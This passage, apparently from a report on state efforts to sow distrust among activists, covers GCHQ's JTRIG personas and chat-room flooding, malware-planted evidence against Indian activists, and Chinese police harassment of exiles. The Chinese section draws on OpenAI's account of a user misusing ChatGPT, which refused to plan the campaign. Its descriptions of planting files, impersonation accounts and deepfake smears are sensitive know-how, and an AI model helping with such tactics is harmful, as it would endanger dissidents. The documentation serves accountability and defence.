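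Dhami distinguished distrust from a lack of trust. People who lack trust in someone may wait and see, while those who distrust someone expect malice, watch closely, and interpret what they see in a biased way. Watching a wrongly suspected person for longer may therefore strengthen the suspicion, which is consistent with how suspicion grew in Wilaya III. Dhami also cited research suggesting that anonymous groups are easier to influence than groups whose members can identify one another, but warned that much of this psychology came from studies of white, middle-class American students.

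### What staff said they had done

The conference presenter claimed that blogs by invented victims had worked in several operations, including one against serious crime and others concerning Iran. The presenter also said that messages to a target's acquaintances had helped JTRIG infiltrate online groups by making its personas more credible.

The staff Dhami interviewed listed promoting "distrust" among their aims. The clearest examples concerned crime, such as making buyers distrust sellers of stolen credit card details. JTRIG also wanted to discredit Zimbabwe's government and extremist websites. Its only stated aim for the English Defence League, a far-right street movement, was to monitor it through personas. JTRIG worked with several police bodies, including the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, which had placed undercover officers in protest groups.

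None of these examples is snitch-jacketing, and one JTRIG operation protected real informers. The Intercept reported in June 2015 that a 2009 memo described "GCHQ's first serious crime effects operation", which targeted a website that was identifying police informers and protected witnesses.

### The operation against Anonymous

Only one GCHQ operation against a political group has been publicly described in detail. In 2011, GCHQ targeted Anonymous, a leaderless collective of hackers and activists who had protested against the Church of Scientology and in support of WikiLeaks. Some of its members had attacked company websites by flooding them with traffic until they stopped working. GCHQ did the same to the chat rooms where they met, in an operation called Rolling Thunder.

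Open Rights Group's *Offensive capabilities* (2020) reports that this drove away about 80% of the chat rooms' visitors. However, the figure referred only to people to whom JTRIG had sent warnings, according to The Verge Today's *Gchq launched cyberattack against anonymous snowden documents*. Within a month, 80% of them were no longer in the chat rooms. To know what the operation achieved, GCHQ would have needed a comparison:

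effect of the operation = share of warned people who left − share who would have left anyway

People drift in and out of chat rooms, and some may have come back under new names. If half of them would have left anyway, the operation accounts for only 30 of the 80 percentage points. Police were also arresting hackers that year, which would have frightened people away even without JTRIG.

The flood also affected people who had done nothing illegal. The chat rooms' servers may have hosted other websites, and Open Rights Group notes that those would have gone down too.

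JTRIG also had agents inside the chat rooms. Mustafa Al-Bassam, a co-founder of the hacking group LulzSec whom British police arrested in 2011, later investigated the unit. In his 2017 talk *Uncovering British spies' web of sockpuppet social media personas*, he said its agents sat silently in up to several hundred channels at once. Every few months one might type "hey" or "lol", presumably to avoid being removed for inactivity.

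One user, "p0ke", boasted of having the names, emails and phone numbers of 700 FBI agents. A JTRIG agent started a private conversation with p0ke and sent a link to a BBC article about hackers, which allowed GCHQ to discover p0ke's real name. Agents also befriended Edward Pearson, known as GZero, and the slides list his arrest and conviction as an outcome, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Docs Show GCHQ Tried To DDoS Anonymous* (2014). This was ordinary infiltration, which depends on people trusting the agent. GCHQ was closing chat rooms where it also collected intelligence, so the two efforts could have interfered with each other.

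### Sabu

Meanwhile, the FBI had a real informer at the top of LulzSec. Hector Monsegur, known as Sabu, was an unemployed 28-year-old in New York who led the group when it broke into the systems of Sony, Fox and the US Senate in 2011. The FBI identified him after he once failed to hide his computer's address in a chat room, according to *What the Sabu revelation means for hackers* (Gallagher, 2012). The FBI arrested him in June 2011, and he worked for them for almost nine months on a laptop that logged everything he typed.

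On 6 March 2012 US authorities revealed that the hacker Sabu was an informer as they announced charges against five other hackers. One was Jeremy Hammond of Chicago, who used seven online aliases. Until the week before, Sabu had been urging his Twitter followers to break into police and government systems, according to *An insight into the Anonymous hacker-turned-informant* (Kaplan, 2012). If he talked anyone into an attack they would not otherwise have made, he was an agent provocateur as well as an informer.

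Hackers who never met judged one another partly by their willingness to break the law, since a police agent would presumably have to hold back. But if the FBI let an informer carry on as before, he would pass this test about as often as a loyal hacker, so passing it was almost no evidence of loyalty (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The day after the news broke, GBH (2012) quoted the technology site Ars Technica: "If you couldn't trust him, who could you trust?" Crooks and Liars quoted Mikko Hypponen, a security researcher, who expected Anonymous to survive but to need time to recover, "especially from the paranoia".

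These were outsiders' first reactions, and nobody measured how much trust the group lost or for how long. But Sabu's exposure gave hackers much better reason to be suspicious than a blog by an invented victim could, because the FBI's account was true and court papers supported it.

The American court papers also explained in detail how investigators had found Hammond, which must have cleared some other people of suspicion. Al-Bassam's British indictment included nothing about how police had connected him and his co-defendants to their online names. Defendants in that position can easily suspect a friend. Al-Bassam suspected GCHQ only after the Snowden documents appeared, and he still has no official confirmation. The secrecy could protect GCHQ's methods and, even if nobody intended it, create suspicion inside the group.

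### Two or three personas each

JTRIG's staff found it hard to maintain more than two or three convincing, active personas each. At that rate, all 120 employees working full-time on personas could have run only about 360, and many employees had other jobs. A persona needed a history, a consistent way of writing and someone to answer messages. Anyone covering for a colleague on leave had to read records of old conversations, which took a long time and did not clearly show habits such as the persona's grammar.

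Staff told Dhami that they had too few advisers in Russian, Arabic and Pashto, and could not use instant messaging with people whose language they did not speak. They also lacked photographs for their personas, and targets who lived nearby became suspicious when a supposed friend would never meet them. Employees had backgrounds in computing, law, journalism, policing and other fields, but most had learned this work on the job. GCHQ began a formal accreditation course in September 2011. Its staff wanted more help with the psychology of trust and distrust.

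Al-Bassam found Twitter accounts that JTRIG appears to have run, by tracing a link-shortening service it had apparently used with p0ke. The accounts posted about protests in Iran in 2009 and Syria in 2011. There were usually fewer than ten at a time, most had no profile picture, and they repeated the same text. The Syria accounts posted only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. British time, Monday to Friday. One of their videos had about 300 views. Al-Bassam's attribution depends on the shared link service and on matches with JTRIG's own list of tools, which are strong circumstantial evidence but not proof.

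The accounts offered Iranians ways around censorship, which Al-Bassam suspects also let GCHQ monitor the people who used them. On one forum, someone guessed that the Iranian government was running such a service to catch dissidents. If Al-Bassam is right, that person was right to suspect surveillance, but GCHQ was behind it rather than Iran.

Chinese police later ran personas on a far larger scale. For JTRIG, the published evidence gets weaker as it moves from what staff learned to what happened to anyone:

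| Method | What the leaked documents claim | What people outside GCHQ have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Blog by an invented victim | Worked in several operations | No known target or effect |
| Messages to friends and colleagues | Helped personas gain credibility | No known target or effect |
| Flooding and warnings against Anonymous | 80% of those warned had left within a month | No measure of how many left because of it |
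| Undercover chats with hackers | Led to identifications and a conviction | The conviction is public, but GCHQ's part rests on its slides |
| Personas on Twitter and YouTube | Used against several countries | Al-Bassam found accounts with small audiences |

The documents prove that GCHQ taught these methods and make it likely that the agency used some of them. They do not show that JTRIG broke up a political group by making its members suspect one another. Dhami found little routine measurement of success, so GCHQ may not have known whether this had happened.

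### Lawful according to whom?

The Intercept asked GCHQ whether it posted material and falsely attributed it to others, and whether it tried to manipulate political debate. GCHQ replied that it did not comment on intelligence matters, that its work was "authorised, necessary and proportionate", and that ministers, independent commissioners and a parliamentary committee rigorously oversaw it.

Dhami described how that authorisation worked. Lawyers checked whether an operation served one of GCHQ's legal functions and was necessary and proportionate. If it would break British law, they sought permission from a senior minister, which could make it lawful. If it would break international law, they considered whether allied agencies would find that acceptable. The committees that approved operations had no specific ethical guidelines, and "necessary" and "proportionate" were open to interpretation.

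Staff considered the danger to their targets, listing "physical harm to the target (either from others or themselves)" among the risks, along with entrapment and incitement. The FBI's George Moore, by contrast, had attributed the absence of deaths to luck. Some JTRIG employees also told Dhami that the amount of deception worried them.

Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who studied Anonymous, told The Intercept that targeting the group punished citizens for expressing political beliefs. Jake Davis, a convicted member of LulzSec, argued in Common Dreams (2014) that GCHQ had committed an offence that could put a hacker in prison for ten years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Used DDoS Attack on Anonymous' Communications*, Michael Leiter, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, replied to such criticism that nobody should be targeted for speech, but that police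 need not treat lawbreakers as off limits online. His argument justifies investigating p0ke better than shutting down a chat room full of people, many of whom had broken no law.

Britain has since become more open about this aim, though not about particular operations. In 2023 the National Cyber Force, created in 2020 to carry out such operations, published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. In it, the government described its approach as using techniques that can "sow distrust" and lower morale among adversaries, and maintained that all its operations were legal and ethical.

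## India, from 2018: incriminating files planted on activists' computers

In June 2018 police in the Indian city of Pune began arresting activists, lawyers and academics because of letters found on two men's computers. A forensics company later concluded that hackers had planted the letters. The FBI had written its forgeries for Communists and Black Panthers to read, but these letters went before judges and incriminated a whole circle of friends at once. No court has established who the hackers worked for.

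### The letters and the people in them

On 1 January 2018 a large crowd of Dalits, members of castes that Hindu society once treated as "untouchable", gathered near the village of Bhima Koregaon to mark the anniversary of a battle. Government supporters clashed with them, and at least one person died. The police blamed the Communist Party of India (Maoist), a banned party with a guerrilla army.

On 17 April 2018, police raided the homes of Rona Wilson, a campaigner for prisoners' rights, and Surendra Gadling, a human rights lawyer. They arrested ten people that June and August based on what they found, as MN (2019) reported in *Nearly 2 years since Bhima Koregaon riots, more holes emerge*. The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism police, later took over the case. The number of accused reached sixteen, including the poet Varavara Rao and Stan Swamy, a Jesuit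 priest in his eighties.

The prosecution relied mainly on a letter from Wilson's computer about a plot to assassinate the prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to LSE (2024). But there were many other files, and according to Frontline the letters mentioned all of the arrested activists. These are some of them:

| File | Supposed sender and recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ltr_1804_to_CC.pdf | Rona Wilson to "comrade Prakash" | Money for rifles and ammunition, and an attack like the one that killed the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi |
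| Ltr_2704.pdf | "Comrade Surendra" to "Comrade Prakash" | Handing over funds for the party's operations |
| Ltr_2_RW.pdf | "Prakash" to "Comrade" | "Comrade H.B." taking over an organisation's work |
| Ltr_2_Anand_E.pdf | "Prakash" to "Comrade Anand" | Praise for progress on a campaign among Dalits |
| Accounts2k17.txt | None | Payments involving "Shoma", "Sudhir", "Arun", "VV" and others |
| Ltr_from_Prakash.pdf | "Prakash" to "Rona" | Party plans, with mentions of "Sudha" and Mahesh Raut |

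Most of these are only first names or initials, but they fit people the police arrested, such as Hany Babu, Anand Teltumbde, Shoma Sen and Sudha Bharadwaj. The last letter also told Wilson to destroy it immediately. Anyone who believed it was real would have concluded that Wilson had ignored the instruction and that his carelessness had put his friends in prison.

Other files described distrust inside the party. A "report" on Gautam Navlakha, a journalist among the accused, described him walking out after failing to win over "VV" and others. In another file, a man who signed as "Mahesh" complained that the party had expelled him while he was in jail. He admitted breaking under torture but insisted that he had "guarded the major secrets".

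### An email from a friend's account

Wilson's lawyers brought in Arsenal Consulting, a digital forensics company in Massachusetts. In *Report I*, written for the court, its president, Mark Spencer (2021), traced the break-in to 13 June 2016. That afternoon someone using Rao's email account repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document. The link appeared to lead to the file-storage service Dropbox but led to the attacker's own server. At 6:18 p.m. Wilson replied that he had managed to open the document.

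He had opened a decoy, which started a chain of events that installed NetWire, a program anyone could buy. Its operator can control a computer remotely, record what the user types, and copy files to or from it. At 7:14 p.m. the program contacted the attacker's server. The attacker had access for the next 22 months, until the police seized the computer.

### Three kinds of trace

Arsenal recovered five copies of NetWire. Two were among Wilson's ordinary files, and his antivirus program had quarantined two more. The fifth was in the copy of memory that Windows saves to disk when a computer hibernates. All five were configured to use the same server. Arsenal also decrypted NetWire's logs from 57 days, which included passwords Wilson had typed and a document he was editing in March 2018.

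These findings prove that someone was spying on Wilson, but a spy could have been watching a real conspirator. To find out where the letters came from, Arsenal turned to the file system's history. Windows keeps a journal of changes to files and gives each entry a number. The numbers normally rise in order even if somebody changes the computer's clock, so an examiner can often reconstruct what happened first. Nine of the ten letters that mattered most to the prosecution had arrived in the same way:

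1. NetWire delivered a compressed archive containing the letter.
2. The attacker added a small unpacking tool, sometimes under a false name such as "Adobe.exe".
3. The tool extracted the letter into a hidden folder called "Rbackup".
4. The attacker deleted the archive and the tool.

NetWire delivered the tenth letter directly. The nine sessions in which the letters arrived lasted about 51 minutes altogether, spread over a year.

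Arsenal then examined 24 more files and tied 22 of them to the same attacker, according to Spencer (2021) in *Report II*. The most vivid evidence came from the antivirus program's log of which program had started which. On 11 January 2018 NetWire started at 11:34 a.m., when someone logged in to the computer. Through NetWire, the attacker opened a command window and tried to unpack a file with spaces in its name, but forgot the required quotation marks. The attacker then entered the command correctly, and within minutes the same window had unpacked the supposed record of a Maoist women's meeting. Because the log linked each step to the one before, Arsenal could trace the document back to NetWire.

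Arsenal also looked for signs that Wilson had ever used the files. Windows normally attaches a tag called an object identifier to a document when someone creates or first opens it, and none of the ten letters had one. Some of the most incriminating letters had been saved in Word 2010 or 2013, but the newest version Arsenal found on Wilson's computer was Word 2007.

These signs are weaker than the delivery records. A courier might keep letters without reading them, and a careful conspirator might write them on another computer and copy them over. Arsenal knew of no other computer belonging to Wilson but could not rule one out. The delivery records, however, show that the letters arrived through NetWire rather than from another computer of his.

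The police also found nine of the ten letters on a USB stick. The attacker had copied them there from the computer on 14 March 2018, so they did not independently confirm the letters found on the computer. About six hours later the attacker moved the copies into a deeper folder, probably so that Wilson would not come across them.

### How far to believe it

Spencer himself estimated that about 95% of claims that someone forged or planted digital evidence turn out to be baseless, according to vLex. Starting from a 5% chance that such a claim is true, the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose an old version of Word is four times as likely to turn up when files are planted as when they are genuine. That would raise the chance to only

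(1 × 4) ÷ (1 × 4 + 19 × 1) ≈ 17%

Raising the probability that the letters were planted from 5% to 95% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. A record of a remote-control program unpacking the documents, typing mistake included, is plausibly that strong, because it would be hard to explain if Wilson had filed the letters himself.

Arsenal was working for the defence, but Spencer wrote that any competent examiner with copies of the two drives could repeat its analysis. According to SabrangIndia's *Bhima Koregaon case*, three outside experts consulted by the Washington Post thought the first report's conclusions valid, though they reviewed the report rather than repeating the analysis, which would have been a stronger test.

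The assassination letter reached Wilson's computer on 20 April 2017, more than eight months before the violence at Bhima Koregaon. If Arsenal is right, somebody was already assembling a case against him, and the violence gave them an occasion to use it. Someone last changed the hidden folder on the afternoon of 16 April 2018, the day before the raid, though that may be a coincidence, since the attacker was active throughout that spring.

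### Who were the hackers?

Arsenal's third report found that Wilson's attacker had also got into Gadling's laptop, through an email sent in February 2016, The Register (2021) reported. In December 2022 Arsenal concluded that the same hackers had planted files on Swamy's computer, as Xavier (2022), a fellow Jesuit, wrote in *Planted evidence led to Fr Stan's arrest, incarceration, death*. Swamy had died in custody in July 2021. The three men's devices held nearly a hundred planted files, according to The Polis Project's *How an unsophisticated malware attack became India's biggest state-sponsored cybercrime*.

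The Wire noted that Arsenal did not say who was responsible. In February 2022, SentinelLabs, the research team of the American security company SentinelOne, published *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence*, which named the attackers and traced them back to at least 2012 through phishing emails sent to hundreds of activists, journalists, academics and lawyers. The team found that nearly identical files had arrived on unrelated victims' computers within about fifteen minutes of one another, which suggests an organised routine rather than a personal grudge against Wilson. It also found that attacks tended to precede arrests in politically charged cases, and that the hackers' activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests". That is a reason to suspect the state, but private hackers working for a client would leave the same pattern.

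More direct evidence came in June 2022, when Wired reported on the hacked email accounts of Wilson, Rao and Babu. Someone had added a recovery email address and phone number to the accounts, which would let them back in if the passwords changed. Researchers linked these details to a Pune police officer closely involved in the case. The Polis Project's *Reference Material* also discusses a police officer's connection to the hacking.

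Wired reported that the logins came from network addresses the hackers had used, and that Wilson's account sent phishing emails to other targets before his arrest. This makes it less likely that an investigator took over the accounts using passwords from seized devices. The evidence ties an officer to the hacked accounts much more closely than to the letters, and it does not identify who wrote the letters. In an extract the Times of India published as *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?*, the anthropologist Alpa Shah, who wrote a book about the sixteen, considered the Pune police, a government cell, the NIA and hackers for hire as possible culprits. She estimated that the hacking would have needed a full-time team.

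### The investigators' answer and the courts

The NIA rejected Arsenal's findings. According to NewsClick's *Bhima Koregaon*, one of its officials called the first report an "attempt to tarnish the investigation" and said that nothing in the Pune police laboratory's report suggested anyone had compromised Wilson's device. Mainstream Weekly's *The NIA's 'No Malware Found' Response to New Forensic Report* (2021) called this response inept. A thorough search should have found at least the two copies of NetWire that Wilson's own antivirus program had already caught, so the laboratory's report is weak evidence that the device was clean.

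Wilson's lawyers asked the Bombay High Court in February 2021 to quash the charges and release him. He got bail only in January 2025, after more than six years in prison, and the judges granted it because of the delay in his case, not because they accepted Arsenal's findings. The Supreme Court had been more sceptical of the letters in July 2023, when it granted bail to Arun Ferreira and Vernon Gonsalves. It treated letters recovered from other people's devices as hearsay that carried little weight against the two men. That reasoning applies even to genuine letters, since anyone can name a stranger in a letter.

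In late August 2026, eight years after the first arrests, a special court in Mumbai had still not reached a verdict in the case. Gadling was also seeking bail in a separate case about a 2016 arson attack, and the Supreme Court had set a hearing for 14 October, according to *2016 arson case* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

### Solidarity among the accused

The hackers gave the accused several reasons to suspect one another. The malware had reached Wilson from Rao's account, and the hackers used other compromised accounts to reach the owners' friends and confidants. A friend who traced an infection to Wilson's address could easily have blamed him. Some of the accused might also have believed that Wilson had kept letters that named them.

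The public record nevertheless shows solidarity among the sixteen. No published account describes any of them accusing another of informing, or a purge among their friends. Many had worked together for years. Gadling had defended the imprisoned professor G. N. Saibaba in court while Babu and Wilson campaigned for his release, according to The Polis Project's *Conjuring the BK16 Myth*.

Some of the best evidence that the accused stayed on good terms is the NIA's attempt in 2026 to send four of them back to prison for attending a gathering at the Mumbai Press Club with others in the case. Rao, one of the four, replied that the gathering was about prisoners' issues and legal matters (Joshi, *Elgar Parishad Case*). The court refused to cancel their bail, ruling that attending a gathering with co-accused did not breach the conditions, but it cautioned all four to take care (Joshi, *NIA Court Rejects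 Bail Cancellation Plea Against Sudha Bharadwaj, 3 Others*).

People facing the same charges have good reasons to appear united, so private doubts may have gone unrecorded. Less is known about their wider circle, where people may have kept their distance for fear of arrest. But the letters were poorly suited to dividing the group. They accused nearly everyone instead of singling out one traitor, and they reached the accused through the police, whom these activists already distrusted.

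### What a device has to keep

In Albertson's case the experts had only two sheets of paper to examine, with no record of how they had got into the car. Arsenal could examine traces of how the letters reached Wilson's computer, so it did not need to find a flaw in the letters themselves. Even a perfect imitation of Wilson's style would have left such traces, which gives this method an advantage over software that looks for signs of AI in the text or image itself.

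But the result took almost three years. The police seized the computer in April 2018, and the defence got a copy of the disk only in November 2019, after court orders, according to the journalist Shreegireesh Jalihal. Arsenal received it in July 2020 and reported in February 2021. It had to write its own software to recover some of the evidence, because both Wilson and the attacker had used programs that permanently erase files. Few activists could pay for such an examination, although some organisations now examine suspect media for them. Spencer told Outlook India in *Unprecedented Tampering In Bhima Koregaon Case* that his company takes criminal cases as well as lucrative civil ones, and accepted this one after a quick look.

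Arsenal was also lucky that Wilson's laptop had a magnetic hard disk, which keeps deleted data until something overwrites it. The antivirus program normally kept its record of running programs for only about a week, but older fragments had survived elsewhere on the disk. The solid-state drives in most newer laptops often clear deleted data much sooner. Daily use also gradually overwrites a phone or laptop's history, so a group that hears an accusation based on a file may lose the evidence by continuing to use the device.

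A comrade who receives a forwarded copy or a screenshot can check even less, since neither carries the history of the computer it came from. The original device can be worth keeping for years. Arsenal recently re-examined a hard drive from an alleged military coup plot that had led to hundreds of arrests, more than 13 years after the drive was first analyzed. It already knew of one session in which an attacker had delivered forged documents under a false date, and newer methods helped it find six more, according to Spencer (2026) in *Unraveling an Alleged Military Coup with a Broken Worm*.

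## China, 2023 to 2025: the police campaign against dissidents abroad

China's campaign against its critics abroad is easier to attribute than the hacking in India, because someone linked to the police repeatedly pasted internal status reports about it into ChatGPT and asked for better wording. Investigators at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, read the reports.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers this one account, which the company has banned. The account's user called the work "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns to discredit, harass and silence opponents in China and abroad.

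Like FBI field offices, the people writing the status reports had reason to exaggerate their results. OpenAI did not explain how it linked the user to Chinese law enforcement, but the link is plausible. One status report described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In 2024, OpenAI had found a site with that name on its logo and tied it to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had in 2023 attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

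### What ChatGPT refused and what it edited

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included hostile comments on social media and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

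OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms from late October. One account had posted five cartoons and labelled four of them as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone saw this material, and the most popular of the YouTube videos had four views.

Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the operators had probably used Chinese AI models running on their own computers instead. OpenAI's published account states only that the campaign seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT after the refusal.

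The user did mention Chinese models elsewhere. In one monthly report, teams in the user's province claimed to have experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which produce text, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. These are *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Other updates mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, and "experimented" may mean very little. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* described AI here mainly as a way to amplify existing operations.

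Some of the campaign's opponents attributed a larger role to AI. The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* welcomed the findings as confirmation that the Communist Party had for years used AI for cyberattacks and online harassment against dissidents. OpenAI has good evidence of the harassment but weak evidence that AI did much of it.

### Three hundred operators in one province

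One status report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that China had at least hundreds of such operators. Ten provincial teams of 300 would total 3,000, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many provinces have teams that large. By comparison, Britain's JTRIG had about 120 staff in total in 2011.

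According to the user, the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones, and used thousands of accounts. The updates referred to more than 100 tactics, including flooding conversations with irrelevant posts and targeting a dissident's mental health. Axios reported that Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, told reporters the operation was "industrialized".

Few of the campaign's posts spread widely. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts drew more than 300 shares or comments. Even those may not have reached real readers, since Spamouflage accounts share one another's posts. In 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online influence operations, found a Spamouflage post with over 300 shares and no sign of interest from outside the network.

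Audience size is a poor measure of harassment, because fifty hostile accounts can harass a dissident even if nobody else reads their replies. The user claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not check most of these claims but thought they should be taken seriously, given the threats and pressure that went with them.

### A death, a scandal and some cloned accounts

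The list of tactics included stoking tensions in dissident communities. OpenAI did not label any of its examples that way, but several of the operations would have made it harder for exiles to trust what they heard about one another or to know whom they were talking to.

In August 2023 rumours spread on the Chinese internet that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. According to the user, operators had made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posted them in bulk. The Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, reported on the hoax at the time, and OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August. The rumour was easier to disprove than an accusation of informing, because friends could telephone Jie.

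The user also described a smear against Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and two other dissidents. Someone had previously accused Wang of sexual abuse, and operators invented claims tying all three to the scandal. As the Stasi's 1976 directive had recommended, they mixed the inventions with a verifiable fact, the existence of the accusation. Anyone who half believed the accusation against Wang might have started to wonder about the other two.

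OpenAI searched for the three names together and found matching posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites, beginning around mid-2023. They always named the same three people. Suppose 40 exiles are well known enough to attract gossip. Wang Dan could then appear with any of

39 × 38 ÷ 2 = 741

pairs of the others, so people gossiping independently would hardly keep choosing the same two. The posts must have had a common origin. That origin need not have been the police, since people copy gossip from one another, and an officer could claim credit for a rumour somebody else had started. But the style and the spread across obscure platforms resemble other Spamouflage material, which makes the user's claim likely.

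Operators took a different approach to Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the user, they posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he had written. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In late November 2025, X was restricting his account, and a search for his name returned several impostor accounts with his picture. Some gave an email address and telephone number that were not on his real profile. OpenAI could not establish whether the complaints had caused the restriction.

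On Bluesky, a rival to X, OpenAI found five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on 5 December 2024. It also found smaller batches impersonating Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's training school, and Li Ying, who posts news and protest footage from China as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". The user said the aim was to create the accounts before the dissidents joined Bluesky. If Hui had joined later, his followers would have seen several accounts in his name, and the oldest would have been a fake. An operator could also use a clone to message Hui's contacts while posing as him, but there is no evidence that any did.

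| What the user claimed | Public trace that OpenAI found | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fake obituary and gravestone for Jie Lijian | An X account posted an obituary in August 2023 | None mentioned |
| Sex scandal linking Wang Dan and two others | Posts on many sites naming the same three people | None mentioned |
| Dozens of cloned Hui Bo accounts | Impostors on X and Bluesky | None mentioned |
| Thousands of complaints against Hui Bo | X had restricted the account, for unknown reasons | None mentioned |
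| Fake "screenshots" sent to platforms with complaints | None | The user described them as AI-generated |
| Forged US county court papers sent to a platform | None | None mentioned |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Hashtag, memes and videos | ChatGPT refused to plan it and later polished a report on it |

### Evidence for moderators

The "screenshots" are the only clear example in these status reports of *synthetic evidence*, meaning evidence forged with generative AI. The user suggested once that operators had attached them to false complaints about dissidents' accounts. The screenshots were meant for a platform's moderators, who know nothing about the person accused and may have many other complaints to deal with. Friends who had written to that person for years would be harder to fool, because they would know how the person writes.

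Nothing technical would have prevented the operators from sending such images to a dissident's friends as well, but the user never mentioned doing this.

According to the status reports, operators also disguised themselves as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. An official told the user that colleagues had forged documents from an American county court to try to get an account taken down, but had not followed through. In China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were genuine. The photographs were real, so software that looks for altered or AI-made images would not have flagged them.

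### Letters about Hong Kong exiles

The status reports do not cover a series of forged letters aimed at exiles from Hong Kong, and nobody has established who sent them. In March 2025 neighbours of Carmen Lau, a former district councillor living in Maidenhead, west of London, received "wanted" posters offering HK$1 million, about £96,000, to anyone who gave information about her or took her to the Chinese embassy. Neighbours of another activist, Tony Chung, received similar letters, and people in Australia received them about the lawyer Kevin Yam and the former legislator Ted Hui. The Chinese embassy called the letters fakes, but the Hong Kong police had put real bounties on the activists.

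Lau moved house, and later that year her former neighbours received letters with her name, her old address and five fake sexual images, according to The Guardian's *Sexually explicit letters about exiled Hong Kong activists* (2025). The letters were posted from Macau, the Chinese territory near Hong Kong. Over a dozen went to flats in her old building and a few more to homes down the road, The Fuller Project reported. In Australia, somebody emailed Hui's employer a poster advertising his wife as a sex worker, and posted copies around an Adelaide address unconnected to the couple.

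Hui told The Guardian that the police had traced the email to an internet address in Hong Kong. The address suggests where the sender was, or wanted to appear to be, but does not identify them. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), police in neither country could trace the source of the images. It contrasted this with a 2024 case in which anonymous accounts posted threats and sexual insinuations about the 16-year-old daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic of the Chinese government in the United States, and investigators later linked the posts to China's security agencies.

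Reports often call the pictures of Lau deepfakes, meaning images made with AI, but Lau told the BBC that they were "AI-generated or photo-shopped". The poster about Hui's wife required no AI, since it consisted of an old photograph of the couple, a headline and a price list.

The letters went to neighbours and an employer, not to other activists, and accused no one of informing. The "wanted" posters invited neighbours to inform on Lau. She could not easily tell who around her might be tempted, and began wearing a cap or a face mask in public.

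### Sexual images and AI

AI played a clearer part in the attacks on women that became public in 2026. In May, Laura Harth published fake sexual images of herself that somebody had been circulating. She is a researcher at Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that has exposed Chinese police stations abroad. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, treated the images as AI-generated and as Beijing's work, according to IANS's *China broadens transnational repression, targets global digital rights movement* (2026).

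Harth told Newsweek that the shame belonged to her attackers. The magazine interviewed four politically active women who had faced such attacks. All were certain that the attacks came from China, and said that they increased when the women published something or when a sensitive anniversary approached. The timing supports their view, but private nationalists would also be angriest then. One of the four, the writer Sheng Xue in Canada, thought such attacks partly explained why China has relatively few female dissidents.

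An account on X used the same method against Apple Peiqing Ni, who founded a diaspora activist group in Britain, after she publicised an event commemorating the Tiananmen massacre. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026), the account posted deepfakes portraying her as a promiscuous drug user and celebrated a false story that she had been violently attacked in London. X at first found no violation of its rules, and suspended the account only after journalists asked about it. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) called AI-made pornographic images a significant escalation of an old form of harassment.

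Older methods could be just as frightening. Su Yutong, an exiled activist and journalist, said in NPR's *Bomb threats shadowed international reporters who covered Chinese celebrity dissident* (2025) that somebody had posted fake sex advertisements in her name, which brought men to her door. The Stasi had used classified advertisements to send strangers to Wolfgang Templin's flat almost forty years earlier.

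### Tibetans, Uyghurs and false event details

Later reports include a clearer attempt to set exiles against one another. Tibetans in exile elect their own parliament and political leader. Before the parliamentary vote in April 2026, 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles in a China-linked network called the leader, Penpa Tsering, corrupt and the election rigged, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026). The network had also attacked him in 2022, with cruder pictures than the AI-generated ones it used in 2026.

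The operators also used real disputes. When a genuine Tibetan user raised concerns about falsified records in a member of parliament's biography, the fake profiles shared the post and added complaints about sectarian infighting and unaccountable spending. Almost nobody responded to the fake profiles, though one post in a Tibetan group started a real discussion.

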